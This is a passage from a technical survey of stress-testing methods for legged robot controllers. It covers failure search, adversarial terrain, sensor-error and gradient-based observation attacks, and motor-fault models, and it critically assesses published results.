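| Adaptive stress testing | A score; the simulator supplies probabilities | The likeliest failure found |
| Differentiable simulation | The policy's weights | One failure per starting point |

### The 2022 comparison

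Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, compared three of these methods directly. They used two standard simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant with 8 joints and the two-legged Humanoid with 17. Their attack multiplied each joint's torque by a factor that stayed the same throughout the walk:

$$a'_{i,t} = (1+\delta_i)\,a_{i,t}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

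Here $a_{i,t}$ is the torque signal for joint $i$ at time $t$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a joint could be up to 50% too weak or too strong, as with a faulty or badly modelled motor. The search looked for the factors that most reduced the robot's total reward, averaged over 100 walks.

Random search, differential evolution and numerical gradient descent each ran for 1,250 minutes on Ant and 2,250 minutes on Humanoid. Differential evolution found the strongest attack and converged fastest on Ant, but did no better than random search on Humanoid. The paper shows the rewards only as curves, so it gives no exact figure for the advantage on Ant.

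Differential evolution used 120 candidates on Ant and 255 on Humanoid. At 100 walks per candidate, one generation took 12,000 walks on Ant and 25,500 on Humanoid. One gradient took 900 walks on Ant and 1,800 on Humanoid.

The researchers then tested the attacks found by differential evolution on 1,000 walks at each attack strength $\epsilon$. On Ant, the reward dropped markedly once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3. The best attack at $\epsilon = 0.5$ strengthened the joints of three legs by 33 to 49% and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the robot and tended to make it fall. On Humanoid, the attacks made no difference at any strength.

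A search that used knowledge of the Ant's body might have found the attack with less simulation. Each of the four legs can be either strengthened or left alone, which makes 16 combinations, including the pattern that the original search found. Testing them all takes 1,600 walks, about an eighth of one generation. This shortcut is easy to see in hindsight, but leaving such a simple baseline out of a comparison can make a general search method look more useful than it is.

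Otomo and colleagues conclude that Humanoid is robust, perhaps because it fell often in training and learned to avoid falling. But they tested only constant torque errors, so an attack that changes during the stride might still succeed, as the learned attacks on the G1 did. Both bodies are also heavily simplified, and no real robot was tested. The paper reports no repeated searches, which would show how much luck affected the results. The searches minimized reward and did not count falls. Equal computing time also doesn't guarantee equal amounts of simulation. If a walk ends when the robot falls, a method that finds falls early completes more walks in the same time.

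### Newer comparisons

We found no newer study that directly compares these methods on a legged robot's falls. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) comes close, but it compares four ways of searching for unusual behaviours in pretrained humanoid controllers, not for falls. Each method could simulate 1,024 candidates per decision, for 40 control steps each, and make at most 30 decisions per target effect, which limited each search to about 1.2 million control steps. The team ran every search with ten random seeds that it had not used to define the target effects.

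*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) compared six methods, including Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES and random search, on 75 simulated soft robots that had to regain movement after damage. With only nine trials per search, Bayesian optimization did better than the methods that don't build a model. The researchers had decided in advance what would count as success against random search and one other method, including better results on at least 42 of the 75 robots. They added the stronger methods later, after seeing how Bayesian optimization performed. The result supports using Bayesian optimization when trials are scarce, but it may not apply to a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once.

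*ROBOGATE* (2026) searched for failures of a robot arm with 20,000 trials per strategy. One strategy spread half its trials evenly and concentrated the rest near the boundary between success and failure. The resulting risk model scored 0.780, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.754 when all the trials were spread evenly. The paper also gives 0.760 for searching only near the boundary, but that figure is an estimate.

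### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every method the same disturbance budget, definition of a fall and number of simulated steps, including any steps used to train an adversary. Suppose a learned adversary trains for 50 million steps and then topples the robot every time, while random search finds its first fall after 10,000 trials of 500 steps. Random search has then used 5 million steps, a tenth as many. The learned adversary may still be the better choice for a tester who wants thousands of falls. The comparison should also report computing time, since step counts don't include the work of fitting a Gaussian process or managing a search tree.

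Repeating each search with different random seeds shows how much of a result is luck. One method might find a fall in 8 of 10 searches and another in 5 of 10, but two methods that each succeed 65% of the time would differ by at least that much in about 24% of such comparisons. Each fall also needs to be replayed with fresh sensor noise, because the attack may not have caused it. If a robot falls in 1% of trials regardless of the attack, a search that tries 1,000 attacks once each will produce about ten such falls.

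A method can score well on a raw count of falls by finding the same weakness repeatedly. For example, the 28 near-collisions specific to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, came from only 10 starting situations. Testers should therefore choose categories before the search, such as direction of fall and supporting leg, and report how many of them each method finds falls in.

Finally, the comparison needs several controllers, including at least one that nobody used while tuning the search methods. Weng and colleagues tested two learned controllers for Cassie under the same range of forces. One was especially weak against pushes from behind and to the left, and the other against pushes from a different direction. A search that starts with pushes from behind and to the left would look efficient on the first controller and slow on the second.

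Such a study is practical. Testing five methods on three controllers, with ten seeds for each combination and 10 million steps per search, would take 1.5 billion steps. That is five times as many as it took to train the walking policy for the Unitree H1-2, or about two hours of simulated walking for each of 4,096 parallel robots.

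## Can the ground be made into a test that finds weaknesses?

Methods that search for harmful pushes can also search for harmful ground. A trained adversary can time a push for a bad moment in the stride, but steps and holes are in place before the robot arrives, so the search has to choose the whole course in advance. Some controller must also be able to cross the ground, since every robot fails at a two-metre wall. Limiting obstacle height doesn't ensure this, because several low obstacles can combine into ground that no robot can cross.

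### Describing ground with few numbers

Simulators usually store ground as a height map, a grid with one height per cell. A 12-by-4-metre course with 5-centimetre cells has 19,200 heights. Most combinations of those heights are spiky noise, so researchers search among shorter descriptions of the ground and use a program to compute the height map from each one.

A few parameters are enough to describe stairs, ramps and gaps. The simple staircases in *VAMOS* (2025) have treads 0.4 metres deep and a step height between 5 and 15 centimetres. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) includes friction among its parameters, with a terrain class called "flat oil" for slippery floors. Such descriptions are easy to search, but they include only obstacles that somebody thought of.

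Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues allow freer shapes by adding up eight bumps:

$$h(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i \exp\left[-\left(\frac{|x_i|}{\sigma_{x,i}}\right)^{2p_{x,i}}-\left(\frac{|y_i|}{\sigma_{y,i}}\right)^{2p_{y,i}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are distances from the centre of bump $i$ along its own axes, which can be rotated. The height $w_i$ lies between −25 and 25 centimetres, $\sigma$ sets the width, and $p$ sets how sharp the edges are. A bump with $p=1$ is a rounded hill, while one with $p=4$ and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 metres is a plateau whose side drops from 85% to 1% of the full height within 20 centimetres horizontally. Each bump is described by eight numbers, so a terrain of eight bumps takes 64. The heights of overlapping bumps add, so all eight together could in principle reach 2 metres.

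A terrain can also be written as a program. In *Eurekaverse*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o write Python functions that turn a difficulty between 0 and 1 into a height map and eight waypoints. A program can describe almost any arrangement of obstacles, but it has no natural list of numbers for a method such as CMA-ES to adjust, so the language model also has to propose the variations. A program that outputs only one height per cell can't produce a tunnel or an overhang.

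### How researchers check that ground is passable

The ground can be built from tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. *PGTT* (2025) assembles stairs, corners and flat floor this way. In *VAMOS*, stairs must lead to more stairs or to flat ground, and the landing must be level with the top step. The rules guarantee a sensible layout, but a robot may still be unable to climb the steps.

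Liang and colleagues instead check the finished height map. They reject a course if any point is 3 metres high or more, or if the height differs between waypoints by 0.8 metres (twice the standing height of the four-legged Unitree Go1) or more. Just over half of the programs GPT-4o wrote passed. Many of the others used the wrong units or called functions that did not exist. The check catches gross errors, but a course with a 3-metre gap between two level platforms would pass, even though the real Go1 jumped at most 75 centimetres.

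In Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, the measure is the robot's own success:

$$\text{Tr}(c,\pi)=\Pr\big(\text{speed in the commanded direction} > 0.2\ \text{m/s}\big)$$

This is the share of time steps in which policy $\pi$ makes progress on terrain $c$, and a fall counts as no progress. The team trained ANYmal mainly on terrains with a value between 0.5 and 0.9. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) later used a similar filter.

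The filter suits training but not testing. It discards any terrain on which the controller always fails, because the value there is zero whether the ground is impossible or the controller has a serious weakness. A tester can show that the ground is passable by finding a second controller that gets the same robot across. If no controller succeeds, the tester still doesn't know whether the ground is impossible.

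### A benchmark without a robot in the search

In *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, Zhang and Yang (2022) set out to generate natural-looking ground of a chosen difficulty. They trained a generator network on American elevation data, against a second network that learned to distinguish its landscapes from real ones. The generator turns control points, each marking a peak or a pit, into a height map of 225 by 225 cells.

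The elevation data have one height about every 30 metres, while the test ground has one every 2.5 centimetres, so a landscape almost 7 kilometres wide becomes a patch 5.6 metres wide and at most 25 centimetres high. Zhang and Yang justify this scaling by arguing that landscapes are fractal, meaning they look similar at different scales, and support it with hand-picked photographs of real ground. But a shrunken mountain range contains no kerbs or broken bricks, and the blurring that removes spikes from the generated maps also softens edges.

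A learned sampler places up to 60 control points, one at a time. It aims to produce each terrain with a probability proportional to a reward, so it keeps generating different terrains instead of repeating the best one. The reward depends on a difficulty score:

$$\beta = 0.3\,\sigma(k) + 0.5\,\bar{k}^{\,2} + 0.2\,\frac{\overline{|h-\bar h|}}{h_{\max}}$$

The slope $k$ is a fraction of 90 degrees, $\sigma(k)$ is its standard deviation and bars denote averages. The three terms stand for edges, slopes and roughness. Ordinary generated terrains scored between 0.02 and 0.05. In the "hard" setting, where a terrain that scores 0.01 higher is about 30 times as likely to appear, the sampler reached 0.08 after only a few hundred samples. Its performance later declined because the researchers had to clip very large numbers during training.

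The score depends only on the terrain's shape, not on how a robot walks. Under the formula as printed, a smooth ramp that rises 25 centimetres across the patch scores about 0.05, at the top of the ordinary range, although its slope is under 3 degrees. Zhang and Yang ran several controllers on the finished terrains and found that controllers with measurements of the ground followed speed commands better than those without. The benchmark can therefore compare fixed controllers, but its search does not target the weaknesses of any one controller.

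### Ground searched against a fixed controller

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues did aim their search at frozen controllers, for Cassie and for ANYmal. The simulated robot crosses each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting states. It collects five penalties: for errors in turning, forward and sideways speed, for hard foot contacts and for stumbling against vertical surfaces. The terrain's score is

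$$f=\sum_j \text{mean}(\text{pen}_j)-\sum_j \text{std}(\text{pen}_j)-2u,$$

where $u$ is the share of crossings without a pelvis collision, or zero if there were no collisions at all. Subtracting the standard deviations favours ground that causes the same trouble every time. Without that term, the penalties on the resulting terrains varied much more between crossings.

The MAP-Elites table sorts terrains by their mixture of penalties and by whether the pelvis hit the ground, so terrains in different cells may still look alike. The Cassie search took about eight hours on two graphics cards and produced 930 terrains. On 598 of them, the pelvis hit the ground in at least one of the 20 crossings. One terrain showed that Cassie consistently veered to one side on a narrow platform, but only when the platform was a particular width. A hand-made course could easily have missed this. The ANYmal search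 produced 1,129 terrains, including one where an obstacle left the robot stuck.

The team also compared this ground with random ground whose bumps all had the greatest permitted height or depth. They tested controllers that had received further training on hand-made terrain only:

| Robot | Collisions on hard random ground | Collisions on searched ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| ANYmal | 13.5% | 40.2% |

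Making every bump as large as possible caused far fewer collisions than the arrangements the search found, so the way the bumps were arranged did contribute to the harm. Some of the difference may still come from stacked bumps.

The study does not establish that the terrains are passable, as the researchers acknowledge. A controller trained on some of the searched Cassie terrains avoided collisions in 95.7% of attempts on the others. However, this success rate counts only pelvis collisions, so a robot that stood in front of an obstacle until time ran out would also have succeeded.

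### Writing new ground from the last failure

*FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to build training terrains for four-legged robots. It runs a saved policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of validation terrains and finds where the robot most often stops. A language model receives the location and cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres and simulator images. It then writes one terrain that reproduces the problem, one that varies it and one that combines the two. The policy trains half on these terrains and half on earlier ones so that it keeps its old skills.

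A Monte Carlo tree search, the method also used in the ACAS X tests, selects which policy to train next. Each node is a saved policy, and each branch is a complete training run. To evaluate a new policy, the search continues training it along three temporary paths of two runs each, then measures how far the resulting policies get on the validation terrains. This favors ground that prepares a policy for later progress, but it requires six extra training runs per policy. Running the work in parallel raised the number of policies added in 24 hours from about 5 to 25.

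Parameswaran and colleagues tested their policy on computer models of two real sites that they had kept out of training. On medium-difficulty routes across the debris site, it reached the end in 85.8% of trials, compared with 28.4% for the best competitor. On hard routes, the figures were 44.7% and 14.9%. At the other site, which had exposed beams and large gaps, a policy trained with *Eurekaverse* did better on one route (25.0% to 10.2%), and *FCTS* did better on the other (27.7% to 23.8%).

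Part of the method's lead in these figures may come from choosing its policy on the test terrain. For each site, the team ran its saved policies on that site's terrain and kept the best one, but the paper describes no such choice for the competitors. The 512 trials per route also don't show how much the result would vary if the 24-hour search were run again. In the hardware test, a Boston Dynamics Spot crossed a pallet, a raised block and a descending stair, but the paper gives no success rate.

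A tester could also use the failure reports, but for a good controller they would have to include rare outcomes as well as the most common stopping place. The most common stopping place is informative when a policy usually fails. But if the policy reaches the end in 90% of runs and falls at one loose-looking corner in the other 10%, the most common outcome is finishing, and the corner goes unreported.

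### When the search only makes obstacles larger

If a search is scored only on how many failures it causes, with no check that the course is passable, the easiest way to raise the score is to make the walls higher. Liang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in training. Their language model normally makes a course harder if the policy reaches more than 80% of the waypoints, makes it easier if the policy reaches fewer than 20%, and otherwise changes the obstacles while keeping the difficulty similar. When the team asked for a harder course every time, the policy improved at first and then got worse, because the terrain no longer matched its abilities.

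Regret, a measure from earlier work on generated training environments, avoids rewarding impossible ground. In its simplest form for this problem, it is

$$\text{regret}(c)=\Pr(\text{best known controller crosses } c)-\Pr(\text{tested controller crosses } c).$$

Both terms are zero on ground that no controller can cross and near one on easy ground, so the regret is large only where another controller does much better than the tested one. On the beam route where the *FCTS* policy did worse than another policy, its regret is at least 14.8 percentage points. On each of the five routes that Parameswaran and colleagues laid out directly, at least one policy finished more than 23% of trials, so these routes are passable in simulation.

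Labels based on geometry are a weaker guide to difficulty. The *FCTS* policy finished 36.7% of trials on the "easy" directly specified debris route, 23.8% on the medium one and 41.4% on the hard one. *LoComposition* (2026) points out that in common simulator software, the same difficulty level can mean different obstacle heights on different types of terrain. *STATE-NAV* (2025) instead predicts how unstable a two-legged robot will become. On rough ground, planners that used this kind of prediction reached the goal every time, while two others led the robot through hazardous areas.

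Recent humanoid work still relies largely on terrain that people choose. *TAGA* (2026) trains on a fixed mixture of terrain that is 30% stepping stones. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 successes in 20 simulated runs over an 85-metre course, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%. The humanoid in *SSR* (2026) faced each real terrain 20 times and also walked 1.3 kilometres outdoors without a misstep. Such trials are good evidence of how a robot handles the chosen ground, but they would probably miss a fault like Cassie's, which appeared only at one platform width.

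### Soft, loose and wet ground

A height map contains no information about grip. In the pendulum model, the supporting foot slides unless the friction coefficient is at least $|x-u|/z$, the horizontal distance from the foot to the centre of mass divided by the height of the mass. With the mass at 0.7 metres, a coefficient of 0.5 allows a distance of 35 centimetres before the foot slides, and a coefficient of 0.2 allows only 14. A wet patch can therefore topple a robot on ground that looks flat in the map. A loose stone is another problem because it moves when the foot lands, so its effect, like that of a push, depends on the timing of the step.

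There is good evidence that a controller trained on rigid ground can cope with some soft or slippery ground. Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal only on rigid terrain, but the real robot walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation, over loose boards and across a wet whiteboard on which an older controller fell. It also completed four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge without a failure. The older controller did worse on rigid steps too, so in this case the rigid and slippery tests ranked the two controllers in the same order. But this was a four-legged robot with a cautious trot, and the result does not show that a search on rigid ground would find the particular patch of mud that makes a humanoid fall.

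Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GenTe*, add some of the missing physics. Their language model turns a description or picture into calls to terrain functions, which can include sand and water as well as shape. In sand, a foot that has sunk to depth $z$ meets a resistance $F_B=az^n$, with $a$ and $n$ taken from experiments, and friction builds up gradually as the foot slides. For a leg in water, they use the standard drag formula:

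$$F_d=\tfrac12 C_d\,\rho A v^2$$

Here $C_d$ is the drag coefficient, $\rho$ the density of water, $A$ the area facing the flow and $v$ the leg's speed. They calculate $A$ as $2\pi rh$, the whole side surface of a leg with radius $r$ and submerged length $h$, but the area facing the flow is only $2rh$, so the calculated drag is about three times too large. A leg 10 centimetres thick, 30 centimetres deep in water and moving at 1 metre per second would meet about 48 newtons of drag instead of 15. People reviewed the 100 benchmark terrains for quality and accuracy, but all the walking took place in simulation, so nobody has checked whether the simulated mud and water make the same controllers fall as real mud and water do.

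## What happens when the robot's sensors mislead it?

A sensor error can make the controller move the robot's body into a fall, even without a push or bad ground. The clearest case is an error in the estimate of the trunk's tilt. An inertial measurement unit in the trunk measures acceleration and angular velocity, and software combines the two into an estimate of orientation. If that estimate shows a lean that does not exist, the controller tilts the robot in trying to correct it.

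### One error through the loop

Suppose a robot stands upright with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, and the estimate puts its tilt 3° too far forward. Software that works out the position of the mass from the tilt and the joint angles then places it 3.7 cm too far forward. Call this error $\delta$, and measure all positions from the middle of the foot. A simple balance rule shifts the pressure under the sole to twice the estimated position of the capture point:

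$$u = 2(\xi + \delta)$$

The true capture point $\xi$ starts at zero, so the pressure moves 7.3 cm forwards and the body accelerates backwards. Inserting the rule into the pendulum equation $\dot\xi = \omega(\xi-u)$ gives

$$\dot\xi = -\omega(\xi + 2\delta).$$

The capture point therefore settles 7.3 cm behind the middle of the foot, which is still within a sole as long as Kangaroo's. If the error is sideways, the point lies beyond the edge of the sole, which is only 4.5 cm from the middle, and the robot has to step even though nothing has pushed it. If the error switches from +3° to −3°, the point where the capture point settles moves by almost 15 cm, so an adversary can disturb the robot more by reversing the error at the right moment.

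A learned policy contains no such explicit rule, but it has to make the same kind of correction from the same reading. The capture point also includes $\dot x/\omega$, so an error of 0.14 metres per second in the estimated velocity shifts it as far as a 3° error in tilt does.

### Which readings are wrong on real robots?

Joint angles are the most reliable sensor readings. An error of 0.01 radian (0.6°) at the ankle misplaces the centre of mass by 7 millimetres, and the same error at the G1's knee changes the torque by 3 newton-metres.

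Many legged robots have no sensor for the trunk's speed over the ground. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) both train networks to estimate this speed from recent body measurements. These estimates can be wrong when a foot slips, because the joint motion then no longer matches the robot's motion over the ground.

Shi and colleagues used motion capture to measure orientation errors of almost 3°, which are large enough to matter. Such errors arise partly because an accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, so a steady forward acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared looks like a lean of 2.9°. The gyroscope helps to correct these errors when they are brief, but it drifts over longer times.

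Measurements of the ground ahead have the largest errors. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists poor lighting, dust, fog, reflective or transparent surfaces and blocked sensors as causes. Height maps built from laser scans also become less accurate when the robot's estimated position drifts or its own motion distorts the scan, according to *CAP* (2026), a study of the Unitree G1. The maps take time to build, so a person who walks up quickly may be missing from them.

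A crooked camera can make a robot misjudge the height of the ground. If the camera's pitch is off by 2°, ground 1 metre away appears 3.5 cm too high or too low, and ground 2 metres away appears off by 7 cm. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) includes camera mounting and timing errors, within preset ranges, in its G1 benchmark.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

If an attacker has the policy's weights, it can calculate which small change in the readings alters the robot's next action most. Let $o$ be the readings, $a$ the action the policy produces for them, and $J(o^*,a)$ a measure of how far the action for altered readings $o^*$ departs from $a$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

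$$o^* = o + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o,a)\big)$$

The attack moves each reading by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases $J$, given by the sign of the gradient. If $J$ is the squared difference between the two actions, its gradient is zero at the true readings, so the attacker first shifts the readings slightly at random.

The method is powerful because it makes many small errors add up. If an error in each of 34 readings can change the action by one unit, 34 errors that all push in the same direction change it by 34 units. Errors of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically change it by about 6.

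Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$o^*_{n+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big[o^*_n + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o^*_n,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any reading more than $\epsilon$ from its true value back to that limit. PGD can follow bends in the network's response that a single large step misses.

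Both methods target only the next action and ignore its later effects. A large change in one joint target may do no harm, while a small change just before a foot lands may make the robot fall a second later. An attacker doesn't always need the controller's weights. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) trains a substitute for the controller using only recordings of safe behaviour.

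### Attackers trained to look further ahead

Two related attacks from 2025 combine gradients with reinforcement learning. STAR, from *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and AGMR, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, both alter reading $i$ by

$$\eta_i = \epsilon\, m_i\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_o J\big)_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if the reading is marked critical}\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

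The gradient still sets the direction of each error. A network trained to reduce the robot's reward over the whole run marks the critical readings at every step. With $\beta = 0.75$, for example, critical readings change by three quarters of the limit and the others by one quarter.

AGMR calculates $\beta$ from the average gradient of the critical readings, $\bar g_c$, and of the rest, $\bar g_r$:

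$$\beta = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar g_c}{\bar g_c+\bar g_r}\right), \qquad \sigma(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ can only lie between 0.5 and 0.73. This contradicts the paper's claim that $\beta$ approaches 1 when the critical readings dominate. It also means that AGMR always directs a good part of its effort at readings it has marked as unimportant.

The STAR experiments used simulated Aliengo and ANYmal robots running at almost 4 metres per second. Their controllers received 34 numbers: the body's height, orientation and velocities, and the angles and speeds of 12 joints. The reward increased with speed and decreased with torque. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal, and each attack ran for 20 episodes of at most four seconds. The paper reports falls as a share of control steps, and the table converts that share to the average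 running time per fall. DI²-FGSM, the strongest rival attack as measured by reward, randomly transforms the input before it computes each gradient.

| Attack | Aliengo: reward lost | Aliengo: time per fall | ANYmal: reward lost | ANYmal: time per fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 s | – | 40 s |
| Uniform random noise | 1.5% | 2.0 s | 1.4% | 34 s |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 1.3 s | 20.6% | 3.0 s |
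| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 0.9 s | 35.8% | 1.7 s |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 28.4% | 0.8 s | 38.2% | 1.6 s |
| STAR | 33.9% | 0.7 s | 45.4% | 1.3 s |

Switching from random noise to gradients matters far more than switching from gradients to a trained attacker. The ANYmal results are more informative than the Aliengo results because, judging by these figures, Aliengo falls every two seconds even without an attack.

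STAR's reward is the robot's own reward with the sign reversed. The same choice failed to cause falls in the ETH experiments. It probably works for STAR because the attacked robots still earned a positive reward at every step, so making them fall stopped them from earning more.

The evidence for AGMR is weaker. With $\epsilon = 0.125$, it caused 10 falls in 30 episodes with a simulated ANYmal on flat ground, hills and obstacles. DI²-FGSM and a variant of PGD caused 8 each, and random noise caused 1. AGMR reduced the average reward most on all three terrains, but a difference of two falls could easily be due to chance.

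In both papers, further training under attack made the controllers much less sensitive to gradient attacks. Neither paper describes training a new attacker from scratch against the improved controller.

### What the pattern of errors reveals

STAR focuses rhythmically on the readings for the body's orientation and the front legs. For a tester, this pattern is more useful than the amount of reward lost, because it suggests which sensors need a backup or a plausibility check and when in the stride to test them. The choice of readings also makes mechanical sense, since a running robot needs to know its orientation and the position of its front legs to place its next step.

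The rhythm is weaker evidence because STAR's network selects the critical readings from the robot's current state, which repeats with every stride. The errors could therefore repeat even if their timing made no difference. Replaying the recorded errors half a stride later would help show whether the timing matters, but the paper reports no such test.

### Would a real sensor fail like this?

No ordinary fault produces a separately chosen error in each of 34 readings at every step. Orientation and angular velocity come from the same unit, so their errors should be consistent with each other. If the reported tilt grows by 3° in a second while the true tilt stays constant, the angular velocity reading should also be wrong by 3° per second. A gradient attack can make the two errors inconsistent, and it can reverse a reading's error from one step to the next. At 100 steps per second, a jump in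 the tilt error from +0.1 to −0.1 radian corresponds to a rotation of 20 radians per second.

The size of the errors is also unclear, because the STAR paper doesn't state the units of $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ applies to the raw readings, it allows an error of 5.7° in every joint, far more than a working encoder would produce, but a modest 0.1 metres per second in velocity. If it applies after rescaling, the physical errors depend on the scale of each reading. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* states that its limit applies to raw values.

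Real faults have a structure over time, which simple models can describe. Here $o_t$ is the true reading and $\hat o_t$ the reported one:

| Fault | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\hat o_t = o_t + n_t$, with a new $n_t$ at each step | Electrical noise |
| Bias | $\hat o_t = o_t + b$ | A sensor mounted at a slight angle |
| Drift | $\hat o_t = o_t + b_t$, with $b_t$ changing slowly | A gyroscope warming up |
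| Delay | $\hat o_t = o_{t-k}$ | Slow image processing |
| Dropout | $\hat o_t = \hat o_{t-1}$, or zero | A loose cable |
| Occlusion | One block of an image shows a false distance | Mud on the lens |

Noise is usually the least harmful sensor error because it averages out. *Perceptive Locomotion with Controllable Pace and Natural Gait Transitions Over Uneven Terrains* (2023) tested a walking policy with random errors centred on zero. When the noise rose to ten times its lowest level, the standard deviation for trunk angles went from 0.6° to 5.7°, but the error in following the commanded speed rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 metres per second. At 25 times the lowest level, the speed error reached 0.37 metres per second. If the errors are independent, averaging over 25 policy steps reduces their standard deviation to a fifth, from 5.7° to 1.1°, but leaves a constant bias of 3° unchanged.

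An adversary could search over realistic faults by choosing when a sensor's drift begins, how fast it grows and in which direction. This requires only a few numbers, whereas a 400-step attack on 34 readings requires 13,600. The rate limit used by Shi and colleagues makes attacks somewhat more realistic by excluding sudden reversals.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) adds random noise to a humanoid's measured distances from obstacles, or delays them by up to ten simulation steps. Despite its title, it tests preset levels of noise and delay rather than searching for harmful ones. An attacker with access to the robot's data can also tamper with it in ways that don't resemble a natural fault. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports that false inertial readings made a humanoid fall.

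### False maps and damaged images

A robot with an inaccurate map of the ground can do worse than one with no map. Ren and colleagues trained one policy for the Unitree G1 and H1 with a height map and another without it. In simulation, they added noise to the map, shifted it forwards or sideways, or raised or lowered it. The policy with the map reached 73.6% of its goals when the map was clean and 48.7% when the errors were largest. The policy without the map reached 83.8%, which was better than even the clean-map result, probably because the terrain had gaps up to 0.8 metres wide and the map extended only 0.85 metres ahead.

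To cope with map errors, VB-Com runs the policy that uses the map until body measurements predict trouble, then switches to the blind policy. It reached 82% to 85% of goals at every error level. The switch often comes only after the robot has hit something. In one hardware trial, a person approached too fast to appear in the map, and the robot collided with them before it moved aside. With the map set to zero, the real robot also recovered after striking two hurdles and after stepping into a gap, but the paper gives no success rates for these trials.

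*PROOF* applies a similar idea to depth images on the four-legged Unitree Go2. One network estimates how uncertain its reading of the terrain is, and a gate shuts out the images when they seem unreliable. To test this, Wang and colleagues blocked whole frames, covered large patches or added strong noise. The robot succeeded in 95 to 100% of the 100 simulated episodes on each of five terrains. A version that had never been trained to walk without images failed every episode, even on rough flat ground. A blind robot can cross that ground, so the bad images must have caused the failures there.

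*CAP* instead trains the G1's policy to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one. The training faults are realistic. A strip along the edge of the image can stay blocked for up to five seconds or for the whole episode, and several whole frames can fail in a row. On the real robot, the policy completed 20 of 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with a partly covered one. With the camera fully covered, it completed all five trials on stairs but none of the 15 on platforms, gaps and mixed courses.

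An error can also persist in the controller after its cause is gone. In one simulated test, the robot climbed stairs with its camera covered and still stepped high after it reached flat ground. It took one extra high step when its controller had been trained against false internal terrain estimates, and two when it had not.

These three studies sampled image and map errors rather than searching for the worst ones. A search could target two weaknesses. The first is errors that look plausible. A gate can recognize blocked frames and heavy noise, but it may miss a clean-looking map that places a stair edge 10 cm too far forward. The second is timing. In training on platforms, gaps and hurdles, *CAP* limited complete image failures to 5% of an episode, or one second. At the test speed of 0.8 metres per second, the robot covers 80 cm in that time. Such a failure may do no harm on a flat stretch,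 but just before an 80 cm gap it removes the images the robot needs to choose its take-off point.

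## What happens when motors weaken, lock or respond late?

A robot can lose its balance even when its policy receives correct sensor readings and chooses a good action, because the motors may not carry out that action. A push ends after a fraction of a second, but a motor fault usually lasts, so the robot has to keep balancing under a fault that its policy may never have encountered in training.

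### Formulas for the common faults

In the formulas below, $\tau_{\text{cmd}}$ is the torque that the motor program calculates from the policy's target angle, and $\tau$ is the torque that reaches the joint.

| Fault | Model |
|---|---|
| Weakened joint | $\tau = k\,\tau_{\text{cmd}}$, with $k$ between 0 and 1 |
| Free joint | $\tau = 0$ |
| Locked joint | $\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{lock}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$ |
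| Torque saturation | $\tau = \tau_{\text{cmd}}$, but never beyond $\pm\tau_{\max}$ |
| Torque-speed limit | $\tau \le c\,(\dot q_0 - \dot q)$ |
| Voltage sag | $V = V_0 - IR$, with $\dot q_0$ proportional to $V$ |
| Delay | $\tau(t) = \tau_{\text{cmd}}(t - t_d)$ |

Saturation is harder to notice than weakening. Suppose one knee can produce at most 120 newton-metres and another has weakened so that it produces only 80% of the torque demanded. When the controller demands 150 newton-metres, both deliver 120. When it demands 50, the first delivers 50 and the second delivers 40. The first knee can therefore work normally in ordinary walking and fall short only in a hard recovery.

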